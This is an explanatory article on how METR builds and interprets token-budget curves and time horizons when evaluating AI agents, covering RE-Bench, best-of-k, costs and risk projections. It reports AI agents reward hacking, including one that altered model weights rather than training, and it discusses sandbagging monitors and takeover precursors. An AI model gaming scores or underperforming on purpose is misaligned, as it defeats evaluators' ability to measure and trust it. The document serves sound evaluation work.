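# Token-budget scaling curves in METR's evaluations of AI agents

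## How a token-budget curve is made and read

A token-budget curve plots an AI system's success on a set of tasks against its token budget, shown on the horizontal axis. The budget is the most tokens the system may use on one attempt before the testers stop it. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, draws these curves to learn whether a larger budget would have changed its results.

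METR uses those results to judge how dangerous a model is. In a November 2025 report on an OpenAI model, METR described two developments that it treats as precursors to an AI takeover: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people. Stopping a capable system too early in a test would make it look safer than it is, but tests need some limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that caps on tokens, steps, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable. Whoever sets such a cap assumes that a larger budget would not change the estimate much, and a token-budget curve is a way to check that assumption.

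### Agents and their tasks

METR tests agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the loop in METR's basic scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage limit. A run can therefore end with a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer because the tokens ran out. Interpreting a curve depends largely on distinguishing wrong answers from missing ones.

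How fast an agent uses tokens depends on the scaffold as well as the model. METR ran OpenAI's o1 in Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold than the basic loop. For each action, Triframe has the model write a plan and six candidate commands and score all six twice, then runs the best one. In the basic loop, the same model could take many more actions with the same number of tokens. In its o1 report, METR therefore warns that comparing absolute token counts across models can be misleading.

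The tasks in the 2025 paper come from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, from Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer tasks, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, working only from examples, took people 56 minutes, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

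### The time horizon

The vertical axis of a token-budget curve can show the share of runs that succeed. That share depends heavily on how many easy tasks the testers included, so METR usually converts it into a 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

To get there METR first needs a human time for every task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without such timings, Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates. Next the agent attempts each task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance. Finally METR fits a logistic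 curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success to certain failure, to the results against the logarithm of human time. With natural logarithms, the fitted chance of success can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Take an agent with a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1. Its chance on a one-hour task is 50%, on a four-hour task 20%, and on a 15-minute task 80%. The fit gives less weight to tasks with many near-relatives in the set (a task from a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n), so that a dozen variants of one puzzle do not swamp everything else. By this method GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, one of about 110 minutes.

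The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When an agent always fails a task, the horizon alone does not show whether the agent lacked the ability or the tokens.

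### Building the curve

METR currently launches six independent runs on each task, about a thousand runs in all, under one token limit and one time limit. A curve needs no further runs. The analyst picks a cut-off below the token limit, counts every run still unfinished at that point as a failure (even if it later succeeded), and recomputes the success rate or refits the horizon. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, so the analyst repeats the calculation at several cut-offs.

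*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) gives the same idea as a formula. If run i earns its final score s at token count κ, it contributes 0 at every cut-off below κ and s from κ onwards. The curve is the average of these step functions over all runs.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs with a limit of 8 million tokens each. Five succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 3 and 7 million tokens. In three others, the agent submits a wrong answer, and in the last two it is still working when it reaches the limit.

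| Cut-off (tokens) | Successes by then | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 20% |
| 2 million | 3 | 30% |
| 4 million | 4 | 40% |
| 8 million | 5 | 50% |

On an ordinary axis, this curve seems to be levelling off, since the first extra ten points took 1 million tokens, the next ten took 2 million and the last ten took 4 million. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, it is a straight line. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who does not check the axis can easily misread the curve. McFadyen and colleagues use a working test for a plateau that fixes the scale in advance. They divide the gain between half the limit and the full limit by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3), and count growth as weak if the result is under one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Here the gain is ten points, so the rate is about 33 points per tenfold increase, far above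 that threshold. With only ten runs, though, the whole of that last gain comes from one run that happened to finish at 7 million tokens.

More tokens can help only the failed runs that ran out of them. Three of the five failures were wrong answers, which are final, so extending these runs could turn at most two failures into successes. The success rate therefore cannot exceed 70%, and it would stay at 50% if neither of those two runs would ever succeed. Extrapolating the straight line would give 60% at 16 million tokens, 70% at 32 million and 80% at 64 million, but these ten runs cannot reach 80%. If all five failures had been wrong answers, the rate could not have risen at all, so it is useful to report how many runs hit the limit alongside any curve.

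That ceiling depends on the rule that a submission ends the run. McFadyen and colleagues let their agents submit up to 999 times, and stopped a run when another model judged that three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. Even so, on their benchmarks for mathematics, medicine and one kind of software engineering, 92% to 100% of unsolved runs ended because the agent repeated its answer rather than because it ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

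When the vertical axis is the horizon, the analyst refits the logistic curve at each cut-off. Systematic errors in the human times can move the horizons a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as big as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error has less effect on the shape of a token-budget curve, because every point rests on the same human times. If all of those times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, which would shift the curve on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

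Uneven steps in difficulty are more of a problem for the curve's shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, while elsewhere it rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A curve that climbs steeply from three minutes to 30 may reflect a small improvement in what the extra tokens let the agent do.

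### Cutting a run short and starting afresh

All ten runs in the example had a budget of 8 million tokens. The figure of 20% at 1 million is the share that had succeeded by that point. The share could be different if the testers started again with a budget of 1 million, because an agent that knows its budget may plan around it. In a July 2026 note on measures of agent capability, METR compares a person who expects to work for a day with one who expects to work for a week. The two would approach the same job differently, so the second person's progress after one day is a poor guide to what the first would have produced.

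According to the note, the two methods give comparable results only if each run depends on what has already happened in it, not on what the agent expects to come. This condition is in tension with the note's recommendation that testers ideally tell agents their budget and how their work will be scored. The more closely testers follow that advice, the less a shortened run can substitute for a fresh one. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

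Some of the curves in METR's report on the OpenAI model have a small bump at the right-hand end. METR attributes the bump to a reminder that prompts the agent to submit its solution when a run has nearly used up its tokens. Some agents then submit work that passes. At a cut-off of 1 million tokens in an 8-million-token run, the agent has not yet received this reminder. It may still be polishing a solution that is already good enough, in which case the run counts as a failure at that cut-off.

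If agents generally pace themselves in this way, a curve made by cutting runs short is too low at small budgets and about right at the largest, where the cut-off and the real limit coincide. The curve therefore exaggerates the benefit of extra tokens, which makes a flat stretch stronger evidence that they add little within the tested range. This reasoning doesn't extend to budgets above the limit. An agent with 64 million tokens to spend might check its work more carefully before submitting, and might hold back some of the three wrong answers in the example.

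Cutting runs short also hides any harm from extra length. A success counted at one cut-off also counts at every larger one, so the success rate can only rise or stay level. Fresh runs under each budget could show a fall, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer runs did hurt performance. But fresh runs cost more, since the four budgets in the example would take forty runs instead of ten. They also add noise, because differences between the batches would partly be luck.

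### What flat and rising curves suggest

If a curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound, and the agent would probably do better with more tokens. How much better is harder to say, for the reasons given in the worked example. METR's July 2026 note concludes that a raw score is enough when a curve flattens early, but that steep returns call for a measure that takes spending into account, and it reviews several such measures.

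Flat curves are harder to interpret because they can have several causes. The agent may have made its last submission, got stuck repeating itself with tokens left, or solved nearly everything there was to solve. A cap on time or on the number of steps may also have ended the runs before the token budget ran out, in which case the plateau is an artefact of the test. In AISI's simulated cyber attack The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off. They suggest that Sonnet 4.5 did so because it was too weak to get further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

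A plateau applies to one model in one scaffold on one set of tasks. A newer model may make use of tokens that its predecessor wasted. A scaffold that summarises earlier work when the model's memory fills up may let a run continue productively past the point where it used to stall. A curve of single runs also leaves out the option of spending the same tokens on several separate attempts and keeping the best. McFadyen and colleagues say that the weak gains they found are a property of their protocol and do not rule out larger ones under another.

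METR has changed its task set more than any other condition. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), agents had nearly exhausted the larger suite, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on it unreliable. A curve can flatten on such a suite because few unsolved tasks remain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A budget is more likely to run out before a longer task is done, so a plateau on the older suites is weak evidence about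 the longer tasks.

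## 2024 to spring 2025: RE-Bench and the first token limits

METR's early evidence about larger budgets comes from a benchmark that measures budgets in hours. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. One problem is to write faster code for a calculation on a graphics processor (GPU), and another is to build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation. Each problem comes with a working solution to improve, a machine with one to six high-end GPUs, and a way to check the score while working. The starting solution scores 0, and a reference solution that an expert developed over much more than eight hours scores 1.

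The 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The agents used public models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

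The agents led early in large part because they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the GPU problem, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a better solution than any of the nine experts who tried the problem.

The human scores at both ends of the range are uncertain. METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score within eight. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR acknowledges that pursuing these two goals together may have lowered the experts' scores at both points, so the fourfold gap at two hours may be too large. For the 32-hour score, METR took the best result from four different experts' eight-hour attempts, which may not match what one person would achieve in 32 hours.

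The comparison is now out of date. The much later Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of about 97% on the same seven problems, according to METR's public run logs as compiled in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* data set. The evidence on how to use a budget is still useful.

### Many short runs or one long one

Testers can give an agent eight hours in one run, or they can split the time using best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts and keeping the best result. For DeepSeek-V3's one-hour score, METR launched two half-hour runs on each problem and kept the better one. For the two-hour score it launched four, and so on. METR chose half-hour runs after a little experimentation and after looking at other models' results, but it gave o1 two-hour runs. The table shows how many runs of each length fit into a budget, and where the human score for that budget comes from.

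| Total time | Half-hour runs | Two-hour runs | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 1 | Experts' scores two hours into their attempts |
| 8 hours | 16 | 4 | Experts' final scores |
| 32 hours | 64 | 16 | Best final score among four experts |

In a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes of METR showed that an agent's score depended heavily on how its time was divided. When one agent worked for eight hours without a restart, its score levelled off while the experts' scores kept climbing. Splitting the same eight hours into half-hour attempts raised the score a lot, especially for the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score kept rising as more attempts were added. Barnes guessed that models of the time eventually went wrong in long runs. Once a model had made a mistake, everything it wrote afterwards built on a confused record, whereas a new attempt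 started without one.

METR's researchers had expected the best-of-k line to flatten as well. Joel Becker (joelbkr), a co-author of the benchmark, recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs…* that the tasks had seemed far beyond the models. The line perhaps levelled off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data it never quite flattened. Becker also points out that a scaffold could run several independent attempts in sequence and submit the highest-scoring one, since agents can see their scores on most of these tasks. The plateau in single runs was therefore partly due to how the scaffold used its time.

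For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the gain from best-of-k is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker can pick out a success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 4, all four attempts fail 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so best-of-four succeeds 76% of the time. Even if a half-hour run succeeds only one time in 20, sixteen of them give a 56% chance of at least one success. A single eight-hour run would be worth choosing only if its chance of success were higher than that.

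The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average across tasks can overstate the benefit of best-of-k. If an agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks in a set and no chance on the rest, its average is again 30%, but four attempts at each task raise it only to 49%, because repeating the impossible tasks achieves nothing. GPT-5's results near its time horizon were similarly uneven across tasks.

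These results don't convert directly into tokens. RE-Bench mainly measures budgets in hours, which allows a comparison with people, but an agent waiting for a model to train uses time and hardly any tokens. The number of tokens per hour also depends on who runs the model. METR used an outside provider for DeepSeek-V3 and warns that the results are sensitive to the provider's speed, which varied. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well with 16 hours as o1 did with one, but it didn't necessarily use 16 times as many tokens.

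Wijk and colleagues report that agents generated and tested solutions at much lower cost than the experts, and that tokens were very cheap relative to human labour. They give this as a reason why the benchmark may understate what agents can do, since agents given the same number of hours as the experts had far less money to spend.

### Work without a cheap checker

Best-of-k depends on knowing which attempt is best. Barnes raised the objection that it might be cheating, because most real tasks have no clear measure of success and people can't reset them and start again. An agent that breaks something inside a working research organisation also creates problems for the other people there, whereas a failed run in a sealed test environment does no harm.

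Best-of-k also plateaus when the checker is fallible, and the plateau is lowest on the hardest tasks. Suppose p is still 0.3, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also one in five wrong ones. If the tester submits the first accepted solution, four attempts succeed 61% of the time, compared with 76% with a perfect checker. Even unlimited attempts succeed only 68% of the time, because 14 of every 44 accepted solutions are wrong. On a harder task, where p is 0.05, the limit is 21%.

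Kwa and colleagues collected some evidence on how long people take to check agents' work. They gave agents five issues from METR's own code repository, splitting one in two to make six tasks, and graded the solutions by hand. A maintainer of the code needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, so grading four attempts would take about 14 minutes. Three of the six tasks took a maintainer only five minutes to do. Easier tasks were quicker to grade, but checking several attempts could still use up any time saved. Outside contractors took eight minutes on average to grade a solution, and their grades agreed with one another much less than the maintainers' did.

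Best-of-k is more worthwhile for longer work, provided the agent succeeds at least occasionally. One of the six tasks took a maintainer almost four hours, so grading even a dozen attempts at it might have been worthwhile. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each made five attempts, and all 15 scored zero.

Kwa and colleagues found that without tests or an answer-checking script, all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was right. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length involved guessing a hidden function when agents had reason to limit how often they probed it.

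Automatic scoring has weaknesses too. In one run that Barnes described, an agent that was supposed to train a model skipped the training and slightly altered the model's weights, which was enough to match the reference model's performance. Keeping the highest score out of many would favour this kind of result, so someone has to read the winning runs. METR briefly reviewed some of DeepSeek-V3's runs and found no cheating. But it left one of the seven problems out of that evaluation because luck played too large a part. In that problem, the agent has to find the best settings for a large training run using only much smaller experiments. Models often did well by happening to pick good numbers, and best-of-k gave them many chances to do so.

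The objection is weaker for AI research, the subject of RE-Bench. Barnes thought that people could build enough structure around the models to get a lot of help from them even if they often failed. Barnes also expected that, on tasks that have clear scores and are easy to restart, developers could train a model on its own best attempts until a single run did as well as best-of-k once had. Best-of-k results are therefore a reasonable guide to performance on work with a trustworthy score, such as making code run faster, but they probably overstate performance on work in which a person must judge every result.

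### Limits of 2 million and 16 million tokens

METR's broader task suites had explicit token limits. In its February 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek-V3, METR allowed 2 million tokens and ten hours per run. The time-horizon paper, published in March, includes an analysis of failed runs which suggests that agents seldom failed because they ran short of tokens.

Kwa and colleagues categorized random samples of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures involved repeating failed actions and eight involved giving up too early, compared with two and 16 for o1. Most of the remaining failures came from poor planning or faulty reasoning. There was no category for running out of tokens, and only one failure per model fell under "other". A larger budget would have done little for an agent that kept repeating failed actions, and nothing for one that had already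 given up. However, the samples are small and both models are old.

Extra tokens could still have been useful if the agents had used them differently. Kwa and colleagues say that their scaffolds made relatively limited use of computing power during a run, and that best-of-k can substantially improve results on some of the same tasks. More than 80% of successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, at an assumed wage of $143.61 an hour. At that price, an agent could make ten attempts for the cost of one human attempt, not counting the cost of checking them.

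METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a month later, on 16 April 2025. The first estimates put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released less than two months earlier. In an online discussion titled *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one reader noted that on HCAST, the largest of METR's suites, the OpenAI models seemed to have a limit of 16 million tokens and Claude only 2 million. The reader asked how Claude would do with more tokens, and wanted to be sure that the larger budget had not caused the improvement.

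A METR staff member replied that the original choice of 2 million tokens was meant to be "high enough to not be a bottleneck". The staff member conceded that this choice was possibly outdated, but mostly did not expect a larger budget to improve performance meaningfully. They also ruled out a change in the tasks as an explanation for the gap, because METR had retested Claude on the updated version of HCAST.

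The difference in limits matters more if many of Claude's runs reached 2 million tokens, but the staff member didn't say how many did. The reader had suggested that Claude might submit its answers well before the limit. If many runs did reach it, a modest effect would have been enough to matter. Going from 2 million to 16 million tokens takes three doublings, so a gain of about 19% in Claude's horizon per doubling would have raised it from 54 minutes to 90 and closed the gap. The staff member said a colleague was already re-evaluating the limit.

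## From November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, elicitation and cost

In November 2025 METR tested an agent running on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, shortly before the model's release. METR allowed the agent 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit until then and sixteen times what it had given DeepSeek-V3 in February.

METR increased the token budget partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model, whose programming interface has no setting for requesting several replies at once. A scaffold that compares six candidate commands presumably had to make six separate requests, each repeating the record of the work so far. The agent therefore couldn't do four times as much with 32 million tokens as earlier agents did with 8 million.

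METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, about 18% above GPT-5's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warns against reading much into a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

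The agent generally used its tokens productively, but METR describes the effect of additional tokens beyond 5 million as modest. METR concludes from the curves for this model and several others that these models were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

METR acknowledges that absolute token counts in the plot aren't comparable across models, and that the reminder to submit lifts some curves just before the limit. The slope over that last stretch partly reflects when agents submit their work, so the long flat stretch before the reminder is a better guide.

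### Choosing a scaffold before checking the budget

METR checks the token budget near the end of its testing routine. According to METR, testers first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. This is the main part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart stops them from tailoring the scaffold to the tasks that determine the score. After the runs, they look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

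The routine usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its runs. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. That schedule left little time for another set of runs with a larger budget, but plotting a curve requires no new runs.

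METR also tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a simple loop that condenses the record of earlier work when it grows too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough.

In February, METR (2026) ran a more careful comparison, testing GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

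In this comparison, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt, and its token-budget curve in Claude Code showed no clear plateau. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary horizon barely changed. One possible explanation is that the agent paced itself, because METR had added messages telling it how many tokens remained. The result shows that a rising curve doesn't always mean a larger budget would raise the horizon much, but a single preliminary rerun can't show how often this happens.

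The software that runs an evaluation can also affect the results. In January 2026 METR compared Vivaria, the system it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. The table gives the 50% horizons of five models on the same set of tasks.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
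| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR compared each model's scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria than under Inspect. It took this as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of its prompts. o3's time horizon was 17% lower under Inspect, a difference about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third higher under Inspect, but the difference in its scores was not statistically significant. The drop for o3 did not recur on METR's expanded task suite, where its horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

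The choice of tasks had a larger effect on one model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR adopted the expanded task suite and the Inspect software together. METR attributes only a small share of such changes to Inspect. A flat token curve does not rule out errors caused by the choice of tasks.

### From a flat curve to a low-risk conclusion

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for other ways it might have underestimated the model. It reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Removing them raised the horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion. METR notes that this procedure is biased upwards, because nobody looked for tasks that the agent had passed unfairly.

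Reward hacking, or getting a passing score by cheating, mattered more. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A few unfinished runs on long tasks could also change the estimate a lot if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens.

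METR also checked whether its suite was too easy to register a higher score. It constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task, which had a horizon of about ten hours. That figure is too high to be a realistic target, since METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after the fact, but it suggests that a lack of hard tasks didn't keep the model below three hours. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR expected to take a person more than 20 hours, though three of the five attempts used the earlier version.

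A token-budget curve can't detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because an agent that intends to fail will produce a flat curve at any budget. METR examined 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor for some and human reviewers for others. The monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR also relied, without verifying it, on OpenAI's statement that it hadn't trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR describes its evidence on this point as weak.

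These checks support a conclusion about future models as well as the one METR tested. To estimate an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do by April 2026, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a starting horizon and a growth rate for each sample. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. It then projected each sample forward and took the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to give less than 20 hours.

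METR thinks even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either of its two precursors to an AI takeover. To speed up AI researchers tenfold, agents would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because reviewing and correcting their code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. To survive independently, agents would have to be reliable while people actively tried to stop them. METR had also found that agents did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, so it treated the benchmark projection as a rough upper bound on practical ability.

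An underestimate of the current horizon would also make the projection too low. The last column of the next table increases METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes in proportion to the horizon. This rough calculation leaves the growth rate and the relative uncertainty unchanged.

| How the runs are counted | 50% horizon | Scaled upper bound for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min | 13.4 hours |
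| Without seven problem tasks | 3 h 28 min | 17.2 hours |
| Reward hacks count as successes | 3 h 48 min | 18.9 hours |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | 26.1 hours |

The figure in the bottom row exceeds 20 hours, but it is deliberately generous, because METR regards the 14 hacks as unambiguous cheating. METR considers even the 5-hour-15-minute estimate far from concerning.

A larger token budget would have had to raise the main estimate by about half to bring the projection to 20 hours. The curve makes that unlikely for one more doubling. If every doubling after 5 million tokens had raised the horizon by half, it would have nearly tripled by 32 million, but METR described the gain as modest. The conclusion that risk is low can therefore hold even if the plateau is wrong by a fair amount. A sudden jump in the trend, from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing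 power, is much more likely to undermine it, and METR says it can't rule one out.

### What longer horizons cost

Reaching the plateau may take a far larger budget than a sensible customer would pay for. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether developers are achieving longer horizons through fast-rising spending. If spending grows faster than the horizon, the most capable agents will become less competitive with human workers, even as the horizons METR measures get longer.

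Ord first asked METR for its cost data. METR explained that its total spending would be a poor guide, because it runs agents until their performance levels off and doesn't try to stop as early as possible. Some evaluations barely reach the plateau and others go far past it. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against dollars.

Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the spending at a point on the curve by the horizon at that point. If an agent needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon, it costs $10 per hour of human work. When both axes are logarithmic, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord finds the lowest such line that touches a model's curve and calls the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Past that point, extending the horizon by another 1% requires increasing spending by more than 1%.

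Ord also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, a 10% increase in spending raises the horizon by 1%. He acknowledges that a tenth is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 for a human. Costs were much higher near the plateau, at $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. At that rate, an attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs about $525. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points, and Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

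Ord acknowledges that the sample was small, that he didn't plot costs against release dates, and that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on o1, an expensive model. The bumps near the token limit also make it hard to say where a plateau starts. Ord infers from them that agents were still making progress along stretches that looked flat. He finds the same link between horizon and spending in the token curves for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but this compares absolute token counts across models, which METR specifically warns against.

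A critic of the essay estimated the cost of individual runs in METR's public records by multiplying each run's token count by an average price for the model, then divided that by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost, and it didn't rise from one leading model to the next. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. With spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the limit.

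Most of the disagreement arises because the calculations divide different costs by different lengths of time. Suppose an agent's successful runs cost $2 each on one-hour tasks and $20 each on four-hour tasks, which is $5 per hour of human work. Raising the cap on every run from $2 to $20 lets the agent complete some of the four-hour tasks, which lifts its 50% horizon from one hour to an hour and a half. Ord's method divides the $20 cap by 1.5 hours and gives about $13 an hour, even though no successful run cost more than $5 an hour. The result is higher because the method divides the spending needed for four-hour tasks by a much shorter horizon.

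The critic's main figure leaves out failed runs. Suppose the agent fails half of its attempts at one-hour tasks, and each failure uses up the full $20. On average, a customer pays for one failure for every success, so a finished task costs $22: $20 for the failure and $2 for the success. Stopping every run at $3 would cut this to $5, but only if the customer knew in advance that successes are cheap. When the critic included failed runs, costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and hardly changed for most other models. Looking only at successes also favours tasks that happen to be cheap. In addition, METR's records don't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive ones it writes.

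Ord's calculation therefore helps estimate how large a budget a tester must allow to reach a given horizon, and it shows how quickly returns diminish near the plateau, but it is a poor estimate of the price of ordinary work. The critic's calculation is better for judging whether customers can afford the tasks that agents already complete, and on that question it is the stronger evidence against an exponential rise in hourly costs. It can't show how much it would cost to turn the remaining failures into successes.

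Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two kinds of rising cost. An agent that takes on a task twice as long and uses twice as many tokens costs the same fraction of a human wage as before. Developers can keep repeating that kind of progress, but progress that depends on spending a growing fraction of the human wage will eventually reach a limit. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its graphs use invented data to illustrate the distinction.

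A writer for the research group Epoch AI objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly afterwards, partly because developers can train smaller models on the output of larger ones, so a task that is too expensive for an agent this year may soon be affordable.

METR's researchers didn't regard cost as a pressing problem in 2025. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), David Rein of METR said that with a limit of about 8 million tokens, using an AI agent for the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than hiring a suitable person. He expected cost to matter more as models got better at using extra computing power.

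In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a cost-based measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR tried the measure on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour, and that agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing time for experiments, which a token limit would not have captured.

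## 2026: curves that keep rising

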